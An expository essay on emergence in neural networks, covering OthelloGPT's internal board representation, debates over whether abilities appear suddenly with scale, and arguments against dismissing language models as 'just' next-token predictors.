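Researchers have run the most thorough tests of this kind on a small network that predicts moves in Othello. In this game, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change to that player's colour.

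Suppose the rows of an Othello board are labelled A to H and the columns 1 to 8. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. Black plays C5, which traps the disc on D5 and turns it black. White replies with C6, which traps it diagonally and turns it white again. D5 has now changed colour twice, but it does not appear in the record of the game so far, which is "C5 C6".

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its only task was to predict the next move. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, so the four middle squares had no token. The researchers didn't give the network the rules or tell it which squares are next to each other.

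After training, the network's top choice was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent. Some of its training games may have led to the same boards as the test games, because different orders of play can produce the same board, but it had not trained on the test games' sequences of moves.

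The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the network with a *probe*, a small separate classifier trained to predict something from a network's internal numbers. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, got the state of a square (black, white or empty) wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. A more powerful, nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time in the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network.

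*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe may be working out the board itself instead of finding it in the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of that worry by training a linear probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. In the best layer, it got 99.6 per cent of squares right, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white. The new labels suit the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours".

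Part of any probe's success comes from easy guesses. You can guess a lot about an Othello board from which squares the players have used, who played there and how long ago, without working out which discs have changed colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses guesses of this kind as a baseline for the Othello probes, and concludes that the evidence for an internal board is strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

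### Evidence that the network uses the board

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the network's internal representation of the board. After "C5 C6", for example, Black can play C7, D6, E3 or F4. If the disc on D5 were black instead of white, D6 would no longer be legal, but B7 and F3 would be. If changing that disc in the representation left the network's predictions the same, they would be wrong about these three squares for the edited board.

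The researchers changed the network's internal numbers until the probe's output showed one altered disc, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for altered boards that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by simply adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the internal numbers, which cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

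People disagree about how much this proves. *Large Language Models and Emergence* finds only weak evidence that the board representation causes the legal predictions, and concludes that we can't yet be certain this is an emergent capability. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says the edits demonstrate that the board "causally determines the model's outputs". The edits seem to me much better than weak evidence, because they changed the predictions in a specific way that the researchers could work out in advance, even for boards unlike any in the training data.

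But "determines" is too strong if it means that the network uses only the board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the right moves in an earlier layer than the whole board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler calculation may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network probably combines the board with shortcuts.

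### The "bag of heuristics"

Finding a representation of the board inside the network doesn't explain how the network computes it. A programmer would write a short procedure that updates the board after each move and run it up to 60 times. An eight-layer transformer can't do this because it has only eight steps to process the whole game.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post by researchers who examined individual units, argues that the network instead uses many separate local rules. One unit in an early layer follows the rule that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. This rule covers only one part of the board, although the same pattern can occur in many places. It is often wrong because it ignores who owned the discs, and later layers correct the errors. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network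 had also learned a compact general method, but their best guess was that it hadn't.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea more systematically in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict the unit's activity. In one layer, the trees accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 units. Replacing such units with their trees kept the network's accuracy high, while removing them reduced it sharply.

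The researchers also switched off the units that recognise one pattern that makes a move legal, and compared positions containing that pattern with positions where a different pattern makes the same move legal. For squares outside the central block, the probability of the move fell below 1 per cent of its former value in 7.7 per cent of the cases with the targeted pattern, and in 0.76 per cent of the others. The effect is specific to the pattern, but in most cases the move kept much more than 1 per cent of its former probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it. The paper also cites Maar, who found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones and don't follow rules of this kind.

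*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) cites work by Vafa and colleagues, who found that the network's model of the game is fragile, especially when different boards have the same legal moves. The training objective helps to explain this, because such boards require the same next-move prediction and the loss at that move doesn't directly train the network to distinguish them. Training encourages it to do so only because the difference may matter for later moves, or because the network uses the same weights at positions where the difference already matters. A crystal's order, by contrast, forms without a training objective that determines which differences matter.

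The network still represents the board. "Bag of heuristics" describes how it computes the board, and the edits show that later calculations use the result. Similarly, a gas has a temperature even though its molecules move chaotically. But the heuristics do matter for the standard that the Krakauers and Mitchell set, which requires the simple description to replace the complicated one. A complete account of this network would need a board, hundreds of local rules, and some circuits that nobody has reduced to rules. That is much shorter than a list of 25 million weights, but much longer than the rules of Othello.

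The Othello network meets only some of the five conditions. It is a fairly good example of "different", but its size had little to do with that. The board is a compressed version of the game, since recording the state of 64 squares, with three possibilities each, takes about 101 bits, while recording 59 moves, with 60 possibilities each, takes about 349. The directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty" are a reasonable example of a new alphabet. The network generalises to unfamiliar games and impossible boards, but not to any task other than Othello. Scaling plays no part, since Li and colleagues didn't get the board by making the network bigger, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version. These experiments don't demonstrate a critical transition either.

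### Freedoms that a task removes

In the Othello network, the data determined what the network learned to represent. Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026) express the same idea in terms of symmetry in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*. They argue that adding a feature to a task breaks a symmetry explicitly, because it changes the objective, whereas spontaneous breaking leaves the objective unchanged.

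Their smallest example has four weights and computes

f(x₁, x₂) = (a₁b₁)x₁ + (a₂b₂)x₂

The complete task has two features, which require a₁b₁ = 1.2 and a₂b₂ = 0.8. Consider first a *partial task* that includes only the requirement on a₁b₁:

partial loss = ½(a₁b₁ − 1.2)²

This formula doesn't contain a₂ or b₂, so you can change them freely, even though that changes what the network computes. Ersoy and colleagues call this freedom a *contingent symmetry*, because it lasts only as long as the task is incomplete. Adding ½(a₂b₂ − 0.8)² to the loss removes it:

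| a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂ | Loss with one feature | Loss with both features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1, 0.8, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.4, 0.5, 1.6, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2, 1, 5, 1 | 0 | 8.82 |

The settings in the top two rows give the same function, so they would perform identically on any task. This is a rescaling symmetry of the parameters, and it comes from the network's design. The setting in the bottom row gives a different function, and only the second feature rules it out.

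You can count the freedoms by multiplying each weight by its own factor. With no requirements, all four factors are free. Keeping a₁b₁ fixed requires the factors for a₁ and b₁ to cancel, which leaves three. Keeping a₂b₂ fixed as well leaves two, and those are the parameter symmetries. Each feature also makes the loss curve upwards in one direction that was flat before, because moving in that direction now changes how well the weights fit the data.

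Spontaneous symmetry breaking can also occur in training. In the two-weight network with weight decay, for example, training has to settle on either the positive or the negative version of a pair of weights, and both versions compute the same function. The task and the strength of the weight decay determine that function, so the symmetry breaking affects only how the network stores it.

The amount of data matters too. Ersoy and colleagues use a known result about large tables of noisy measurements, with as many inputs as outputs. If a feature has strength η and the noise has size T, the direction that a standard method recovers overlaps with the true one by

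1 − T²/η²

or not at all if T is greater than η. The noise T shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Suppose that T is 1.02. The feature of strength 1.2 then has an overlap of 0.28, while the feature of strength 0.8 is lost in the noise. With four times as many examples, T is 0.51 and the overlaps are 0.82 and 0.59. An increase in quantity has made a new feature detectable, but the feature was in the source of the data all along.

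These results are narrow in scope. The researchers demonstrate the mechanism analytically for linear networks but only numerically for deep linear ones, which can compute no more than a single linear layer can. Other studies have found similar transitions in nonlinear networks by varying the weight decay, but nobody has checked whether a feature removes a freedom in the same way there. The sequence of partial tasks is also a device for analysis. Ordinary training uses the whole task from the start, so the objective doesn't lose its symmetries one by one as the network learns.

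### What the difference does to the argument

Sceptics who say that a network only reflects its data are right that its structure comes from the data. Silicon and oxygen form quartz wherever the conditions are right, but the structure of an Othello network depends on whose games it trained on. Li and colleagues also trained their network design on games between expert players, and its predictions then depended on many squares irrelevant to whether a move is legal. This makes sense, because experts choose moves to win.

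A network's order comes from its training, which weakens the analogy with crystals. Physicists can predict from the rules and the number of spins alone that a large enough magnet will keep its direction for longer than the age of the universe. No such argument shows that a network will acquire an ability just because it has more weights. Someone who forecasts a new ability has to say what in the data or the objective would produce it. For example, if a bigger Othello network were trained on moves picked without regard to the rules, representing the board would not help it predict the next move.

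But the sceptic can't infer a limit on what the structure can do from its origin in the training data alone. The game records contained no pictures of a board, yet the network came to represent one because doing so helped it predict the records. The network does reflect its data in the sense that the board was implicit in the games, but it isn't limited to repeating sequences from its training.

Anderson's scheme also included order that comes from outside. He placed structures that serve a purpose and strings that carry information, such as DNA, above crystals. The chemistry of DNA allows its letters to occur in many orders, and natural selection favoured the orders that work. So DNA and the rest of a living thing contain knowledge that came from outside. Anderson still objected to calling human beings "only" chemistry. If a history of selection doesn't justify "only" for humans, a history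 of training doesn't justify it for a network.

This defence relies on the least developed part of Anderson's article, together with his general point that a correct low-level account may lack the concepts needed to understand a system. Anderson described his account of the higher stages as speculation, and his exact results concern molecules, crystals and superconductors. The Othello network supports the general point well. Its objective and weights were public, but researchers still needed the idea of "mine" and "yours" before a simple probe could find the board.

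The Krakauers and Mitchell raise the possibility that text already contains a nearly complete description of the world, in which case a language model could match that description piece by piece without forming any simpler one of its own. They say there is no definitive evidence for this. If it were true, it would count heavily against calling the model's abilities emergent. But a system that accurately reproduced everything people have written about chemistry would still be very capable and could be dangerous.

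Reinforcement learning also makes it less clear what counts as a model's data, because the weights then reflect whatever earned a high score, which may include methods nobody wrote down.

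## Whether new abilities appear suddenly with scale

In AI, people who quote Anderson's title usually mean that a bigger model will do things smaller ones can't, and often that it will start doing them abruptly. The Othello network provides little evidence about this, because its representation of the board didn't depend on making the network bigger. Most of the evidence comes from giving the same tests to language models of very different sizes.

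### Steinhardt's argument

In January 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in an essay that future AI systems will be qualitatively different from present ones. He started from "More Is Different" and used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase, keeping "phase transition" for the sharp cases. His examples included uranium, which needs enough material in one place for a chain reaction, as a sharp change, and people specialising more as a population grows, as a gradual one.

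He gave four examples from the history of AI:

| What increased | What changed |
|---|---|
| Storage | Computers could learn translation from data. A researcher proposed this in 1949, but IBM published its first such model in 1988. In 2021 dollars, a gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. |
| Computing power and data | Deep neural networks overtook methods that engineers had built by hand, for instance in translation. |
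| Model size | GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do new tasks from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, although nobody had trained them for those tasks. |
| Training time | In grokking, a network answered its training questions perfectly after 1,000 steps but began to answer new ones only after about 100,000. |

Most machine-learning researchers predict the future by extending trends. Steinhardt argued that this method undermines itself. He dated his four changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, so one of the trends is that trends break more and more often. He admitted that four cases were a small sample and that his list probably suffered from selection bias. He therefore looked at other sciences too, and found that such changes are common there, especially in biology.

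The examples show that quantity can matter a great deal, but only those of GPT-3 and grokking concern how one kind of network behaves as it gets larger or trains for longer. Cheaper storage and faster chips changed what engineers could attempt, and the changes took decades.

### Emergent abilities

Five months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) adapted Steinhardt's definition of emergence, which it traced back to Anderson, and defined a narrower term for language models. It calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Performance stays near chance until models reach a certain size and then rises well above chance, a pattern the paper calls a phase transition.

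The standard example is adding three-digit numbers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives results for versions of the model in several sizes. The researchers put up to 50 worked examples in the prompt, asked questions such as "What is 556 plus 497?", and counted only answers that were completely right:

| Weights | Two-digit sums right | Three-digit sums right |
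|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.9% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

There was no version between 13 and 175 billion weights, so the table can't show how suddenly accuracy rose between them. On three-digit sums, the 13-billion-weight model got 1.4 per cent right with no worked example and 15.4 per cent with one. So the size at which a model counts as having this ability also depends partly on the prompt.

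Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in other model families and other tasks. One task was Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even with 175 billion weights. Its developers suggested that the reason might be the architecture or the training objective, since GPT-3 had learned to predict text from left to right instead of filling in blanks. Then a Google model called PaLM, which also predicted from left to right, did better than chance with 540 billion weights. GPT-3's failure therefore didn't show that next-token predictors can't do the task.

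### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens, that a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that the answer counts only if all ten are right. The chance of scoring is then *p*¹⁰:

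| p | Loss per token (−ln p) | Average number of tokens right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 90% |

A researcher would see steady improvement down the table when counting correct tokens, but almost no improvement and then a sudden ability when counting only complete answers.

A short test exaggerates the effect. If a model gets one answer in a thousand right and the test has 100 questions, there is a 90 per cent chance that it gets none right (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90) and looks completely incapable. Multiple-choice tests can also make gradual improvement look sudden, because the model scores only if it gives the right option the highest probability. With two options, a rise in that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score on the question from zero to one.

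Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on models in the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers and changed the score to *token edit distance*, the number of tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct an answer. Performance then improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but asked many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

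They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on it appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple choice. When they replaced the multiple-choice score for Google's LaMDA models with one that depends on the probability the model assigns to the right answer, the jumps disappeared. BIG-Bench also has close to 90,000 combinations of test, score and model family, so some would look like jumps by chance.

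"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment that created a jump on purpose. The researchers trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got bigger, but the number of images reconstructed to within a chosen error rose sharply at a certain size.

The argument explains much of the GPT-3 addition result, though perhaps not all of it. If the model gets each of three pieces of a three-digit sum right or wrong independently, its accuracy per piece is the cube root of its accuracy on the whole sum. This gives 20 per cent per piece at 2.7 billion weights, 21 per cent at 6.7 billion, 44 per cent at 13 billion and 93 per cent at 175 billion. Between 6.7 and 13 billion weights, accuracy on whole sums rises ninefold, but accuracy per piece only doubles. That doubling still follows a two-and-a-half-fold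 increase in model size that changed almost nothing. The estimate is crude because carrying makes the digits depend on each other and the model's tokens may not match the digits.

Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't settle whether new abilities appear suddenly with their own arithmetic tests. They had access to only four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest was 26 times as big as the next. A curve through four points with a gap that large can look smooth even if performance jumps somewhere in the gap.

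### Replies to the scoring objection

Wei and colleagues had already called the scoring rule at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appear on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly right. The multiple-choice effect explains those jumps fairly well. Wei and colleagues' own measurements also support Schaeffer's side, since on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved in small models whose accuracy was still at chance. They correctly pointed out that this didn't let anyone predict the model size at which accuracy would jump.

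Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If a model answers 2724, changing one digit corrects it, yet the answer is off by 7,000. This is a fair point about usefulness, and the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters in practice, as with a computer program that won't run if one character is wrong. But the objection doesn't show that anything inside the model changed suddenly.

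Berti and colleagues also cite tasks where jumps remain under a score that gives partial credit, including French-to-English translation. The translation example is weaker than it looks, because Steinhardt measured it with BLEU, which can itself create a jump. BLEU matches sequences of one to four words in a translation against a reference, then multiplies the results together. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a perfect three-word translation can score zero, because it contains no sequence of four words.

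A 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, summarised by Berti and colleagues, is better evidence of sudden change. They mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of web text and trained models on the mixture. Below a critical proportion of biographies, a model memorised essentially none of the facts, even after each had appeared thousands of times. There was a similar threshold in model size. Both thresholds appeared in the loss, which has no pass/fail cutoff that could have produced them.

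Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that their argument was about some of the emergent abilities people had already claimed for language models, and that they were not claiming such models cannot display emergent abilities. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Training a large model is expensive, so researchers usually have only one model at each size and can't see how much results vary between training runs. According to Berti and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues measured this variation in 2026 by training 200 to 250 small transformers at each size on counting and addition, with different random starting weights. Near the size where the ability appeared, some runs learned the task and others failed, with few in between. The proportion of successful runs rose smoothly with size.

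Suppose the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent, and that successful runs score 95 and failed ones 0. The average scores are 9.5, 28.5, 57 and 85.5, a gradual rise. But someone who trains one model at each size has about a one in three chance of getting 0, 0, 95, 95, which looks like a sudden jump. Successful and failed runs still formed two separate groups when Zhao and colleagues switched to a per-token loss, so the split isn't a scoring effect. They got a similar result from 80 runs on real text, in which they reset part of two existing Qwen models and continued training.

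Sun and Wang (2025), also in Berti and colleagues' survey, seem to have found the opposite. They analysed 1,186 models on six public tests and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any test. But the models came from many developers and had different designs and training data. If each model family jumps at a different size, a curve through thousands of models will be gradual even though every family jumps. Their result is good evidence against a single size at which every model gains an ability, but weak evidence about individual models.

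*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links the random outcomes to the attention patterns that form inside the network. It uses Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten random starts for each size. Abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned the patterns that a task needed. Bigger models succeeded more often.

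So the random initialization here determines whether a model can do the task at all, as well as which role each of its interchangeable hidden units takes.

### Comparison with a physical phase transition

Wei and colleagues borrowed the term "phase transition" from physics, where it has a fairly exact meaning. Physicists vary a *control parameter*, such as temperature, and measure an *order parameter* that describes the system's overall state, such as the magnetisation of a magnet. In a large system, the order parameter changes abruptly or starts to grow from zero at a critical value of the control parameter. The change gets sharper as the number of particles grows.

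Magnets made of the same iron behave alike at the same temperature, but for language models it isn't clear what the control parameter is. Wei and colleagues mostly used the amount of computation in training, but they acknowledged that no single number captures all aspects of scale. Chinchilla, for example, has a quarter as many weights as an earlier model called Gopher but took about as much computation to train. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights did better than chance while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

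The order parameter in these studies is usually a test score, which depends on the prompt and the scoring rule as well as the model. When a graph plots that score against model size, it can't show whether the change gets sharper as models grow. To test that, researchers would have to vary something else, such as the amount of training, and repeat the experiment with larger and larger models.

The best candidate for a real transition comes from a 2022 study of 34 transformers by Olsson and colleagues, described in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025). They measured how much a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text. In every model with more than one layer, the improvement rose abruptly, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The improvement is a difference in loss, and 0.4 means the model gives the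 right token about one and a half times the probability it gave with less text. At the same time, the models formed *induction heads*, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

This transition has a clear control parameter (the amount of training), a measure with no cutoff, and a known mechanism. There is still no evidence that it sharpens as models grow, because the review gives the same range of training for models of all sizes. It also happens during training, whereas people who worry about the next, larger model want to know about changes with size.

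Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition in a much smaller model, with 3.6 million weights. It learned from a small collection of Shakespeare to produce text one character at a time. They tracked the lengths of its words, how many were real, and how much the statistics of its output varied. Several of these measures changed together early in training, as the output changed from fragments of letters to words, while the loss showed nothing unusual.

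They argue that using several measures answers the scoring objection, but it does so only partly, because a five-letter word counts as correct only if all five letters are right, which is another all-or-nothing score. They also studied one model at one size, so their experiment can't show whether the change sharpens as models grow, and a bend in one curve could have many causes.

The theory is further along for grokking. Hong and Hong summarise work by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel on a two-layer network that learns modular addition. The equations for this network have two low points, one for memorising the examples and one for the general rule. As training conditions change, the second becomes the lower one and the network switches abruptly to the general rule, much as water freezes. This can reasonably be called a phase transition, but the network is idealised. For deep learning in general,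 Hong and Hong repeat other physicists' caution that the term is a metaphor, because networks in training are far from the thermal equilibrium that the physical theory assumes.

### Forecasting abilities from smaller models

If abilities improve smoothly even when they seem to appear suddenly, it should be possible to forecast them. Scaling laws, however, predict only the loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes how the predictable loss encourages developers to build ever larger models, while the unpredictable abilities make it hard to anticipate what will happen when those models are released.

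Berti and colleagues list several newer methods for predicting how larger models will perform. One, called PassUntil, lets a small model retry a task until it succeeds. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries appears unable to do the task on an ordinary test, but PassUntil can distinguish it from one that succeeds once in ten thousand. Researchers can then extend the trend to larger models. Other methods predict a larger model's loss and use it to estimate the model's performance on a task.

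Du and colleagues found some support for using the loss to predict when abilities appear. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested them repeatedly during training. On several tests, including a 57-subject exam called MMLU, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a threshold, then rose quickly. The threshold was about the same for all three model sizes, and the quick rise remained when they used scores based on probabilities. A developer who knows the threshold and can predict the loss can therefore predict when the ability will appear.

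But Du and colleagues could identify the loss threshold only because their models had crossed it, so their method can't identify the threshold for an ability that no model has yet. Loss can also be a misleading guide to ability. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same average loss but very different abilities when the test material differed from the training data.

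And like any other test, these methods work only for an ability that somebody has thought of.

### Gradual change can still need new concepts

Anderson's argument doesn't depend on sudden changes. The molecules in his sequence from ammonia to sugar turn inside out less and less often as they get larger, but they don't suddenly acquire a fixed shape at any particular size. Magnets and superconductors, by contrast, have sharp transitions. In both cases, people needed an idea that the equations alone didn't give them, such as the pyramid shape or broken symmetry.

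*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that Wei and colleagues' definition excludes abilities that develop smoothly with size, because someone could have predicted them by extending the curve. So the word "emergence" is used for two different claims, and Schaeffer and colleagues specified that they were criticizing the claim that a model's outputs change sharply and unpredictably. Their objection seriously weakens that claim, though the experiments with many random starts suggest that some of the jumps in individual models are real.

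Schaeffer went further in discussing the work with Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. "With bigger models, you get better performance," he said, but there was no evidence that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. The experiments don't test this, because they compare two ways of scoring a model's answers and neither involves the model's parts.

Whether an ability appears suddenly is a separate question from whether understanding it requires new concepts. In the network that learned modular addition, the answers improved suddenly and the internal circles developed gradually, but researchers needed the idea of the circles either way. Even if GPT-3's digit-by-digit accuracy had risen smoothly from the smallest version to the largest, that trend wouldn't explain how the model adds or which sums it will get wrong. Nor could anyone have derived that trend from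 the objective of predicting the next token.

A jump doesn't show that new concepts are needed either, because a scoring rule can produce a jump. Berti and colleagues also conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense.

Predicting a large model's abilities by extending smooth curves from smaller models is consistent with Anderson's claim that you can't understand large collections of particles by extrapolating from a few. The smaller models already have hundreds of millions of weights, so these forecasts are more like predicting the behaviour of a large crystal from a small one, which physicists can often do. The equivalent of Anderson's few particles would be a handful of hidden units, and no forecaster starts from those. Still, if such forecasts turn out to be reliable, people will be able to predict some abilities without understanding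 them, and "More Is Different" will be a weaker reason to expect surprises from the next model.

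## What the argument refutes and what it leaves standing

Someone who says that a language model is "just" predicting the next token is also forecasting what it can do, but from a description of the model instead of from a trend. Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A language model's basic operation is predicting the next token.
2. Predicting the next token is simple.
3. A system whose basic operation is simple can do only simple things.
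4. Reasoning, planning and scientific research are not simple.
5. Therefore a language model can't reason, plan or do scientific research.

People who argue this way usually go straight from 1 and 2 to 5, leaving out the premise that simple operations produce only simple results. Without that premise, a fact about how the model operates has no bearing on what it can do.

### How Anderson's argument removes the hidden premise

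The hidden premise is a claim about every system, so one exception refutes it. A superconductor is an exception. Its nuclei and electrons attract and repel one another by known rules, but nothing in the behaviour of a few of them resembles the loss of all electrical resistance.

A defender might reply that superconductivity isn't an ability in the way reasoning is, and narrow the premise to the claim that simple operations can't produce thinking. Superconductivity doesn't refute this narrower premise, but the premise needs its own argument. The general version at least sounded like common sense, whereas it isn't obvious why simple operations should be able to produce many complicated things but not thinking.

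Other people argue that they know what the model does at the lowest level, that nothing there looks like reasoning, and that the model therefore doesn't reason. This argument doesn't claim that simple operations have simple results, but it does assume that an ability would show up in the basic description if the system had it. Anderson denied this assumption when he rejected the constructionist hypothesis, and superconductivity is a counterexample to it. Physicists knew from experiments that some metals lost all their electrical resistance, but nobody could explain why for 30 years after they had the necessary laws.

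Anderson's argument refutes only a premise, so the conclusion that language models can't do scientific research could still be true for some other reason.

The premise that predicting the next token is simple is also weak, for reasons that don't depend on physics. The task is simple to describe, but doing it well can be as hard as any problem people write about. If a text reads "17 × 24 =", the next tokens are the digits of 408, and a system that reliably gives them a high probability must have some way of getting the product.

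The form of the output doesn't limit a system's abilities either. By a basic rule of probability, the chance that any source of text produces a particular text is

P(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

For a pocket calculator, a parrot or a chess grandmaster who sends her moves by telegram, each possible next symbol has some probability given everything so far. The same would be true of a perfect mathematician who answered by text. So if "next-token predictor" means only a system that produces text one token at a time, with some probability for each token, the label doesn't rule out any ability that could be demonstrated in writing. Any limit has to come from something else, such as the size of the network, the amount of arithmetic it can do per token, or what training rewarded.

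### The Redescription Fallacy

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call the faulty step the *Redescription Fallacy*. They define it as arguing that a system can't model some cognitive capacity simply because someone can explain its operations in less abstract, more deflating terms. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is just hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't produce thought because it is just neurons firing.

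They add that such an argument is valid if it comes with evidence that a system of that description cannot do the thing in question.

Some arguments about neural networks meet the condition. Suppose a network should output 0, 1 and 0 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. If its layers only multiply and add, its output graphs as a straight line, however many layers it has and however long engineers train it. A straight line can't go up and then come down, so "it just multiplies and adds" is a sound reason to conclude that this network can't do the task.

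Now let the network also replace negative numbers with zero. Two hidden units are then enough:

f(x) = max(0, x − 1) − 2 × max(0, x − 2)

This gives 0, then 1, then 2 − 2 = 0. Someone could dismiss the second network as "just arithmetic" as easily as the first, but the proof no longer applies to it. Mathematicians have proved something close to the opposite, that networks of this general kind can approximate a very wide range of functions if they have enough units. That result shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

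### Replies from biology

Hussain and colleagues answer the dismissal by joking that if a simple training objective meant a simple system, human beings would be "just next-child producers", because natural selection favoured whatever led to more surviving offspring. They acknowledge that our ancestors' environment may have been richer than a collection of online text, and that our ancestors also had to compete for resources. But people wrote most of that text for reasons, and a model could predict it better by learning to represent those reasons.

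They distinguish this dismissal from "it's just a machine", which in its strongest form defines cognition as something only humans have. They accept that this position is logically valid but object that it is unproductive, since biologists learned a good deal by applying words like "emotion" and "self-awareness", once reserved for humans, to other animals.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that calling AI "just" next-token prediction confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution shaped the human genome, which is too small to contain a person's native language or their mother's face, so the genome instead builds a brain that learns. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensation and correcting its errors. What it learns includes the ordinary steps people follow when they do sums. In his comparison, AI companies correspond to evolution,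 next-token prediction to predicting sensations, and whatever the network does inside to what the brain learns. On this account, people are predictors at the same level as AI is.

The evolutionary half of this comparison is less open to dispute. Predictive coding is an influential theory of the brain, but Alexander says his account of how a child learns addition by prediction is an oversimplification. His argument against "just" does not depend on that account, because natural selection clearly produced creatures who can do mathematics.

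*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) also draws on biology, comparing the dismissal with the "gene's eye view", a once prominent research programme that explained evolution and development from the standpoint of the gene. It grants that engineers design and train language models around next-token prediction, but adds that users want a joke or some advice, so just any next token wouldn't satisfy them.

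The piano, the brain and natural selection each refute the hidden premise without physics. Biology is also the better answer to people who argue from the training objective, since a metal has no training and no history of selection. Anderson's examples suit replies to people who argue from the parts, by saying that a model is only matrix multiplication. They are also harder to dismiss, because a sceptic who believes that brains are special can reject any comparison with a brain but has no such reason to reject one with a superconductor.

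The analogies show that the inference fails, but they mostly don't explain why. Anderson's examples from physics explain in detail why someone can have a correct and complete description of a system and still be unable to predict what it will do.

### Not ruled out is not the same as present

A litre of air contains about 2.5×10²² molecules and has properties that a single molecule lacks, such as temperature and the ability to carry sound. It is therefore "different" in the sense of Anderson's title, but it isn't intelligent. Anderson left liquids, gases and glasses out of his series of broken symmetries because, he said, in any real sense they are more symmetric. A large collection doesn't have to become organised, and if it does, the organisation doesn't have to be useful.

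The argument can show only that describing a model as a next-token predictor doesn't rule out an ability. Someone who believes a model has the ability needs evidence from that model.

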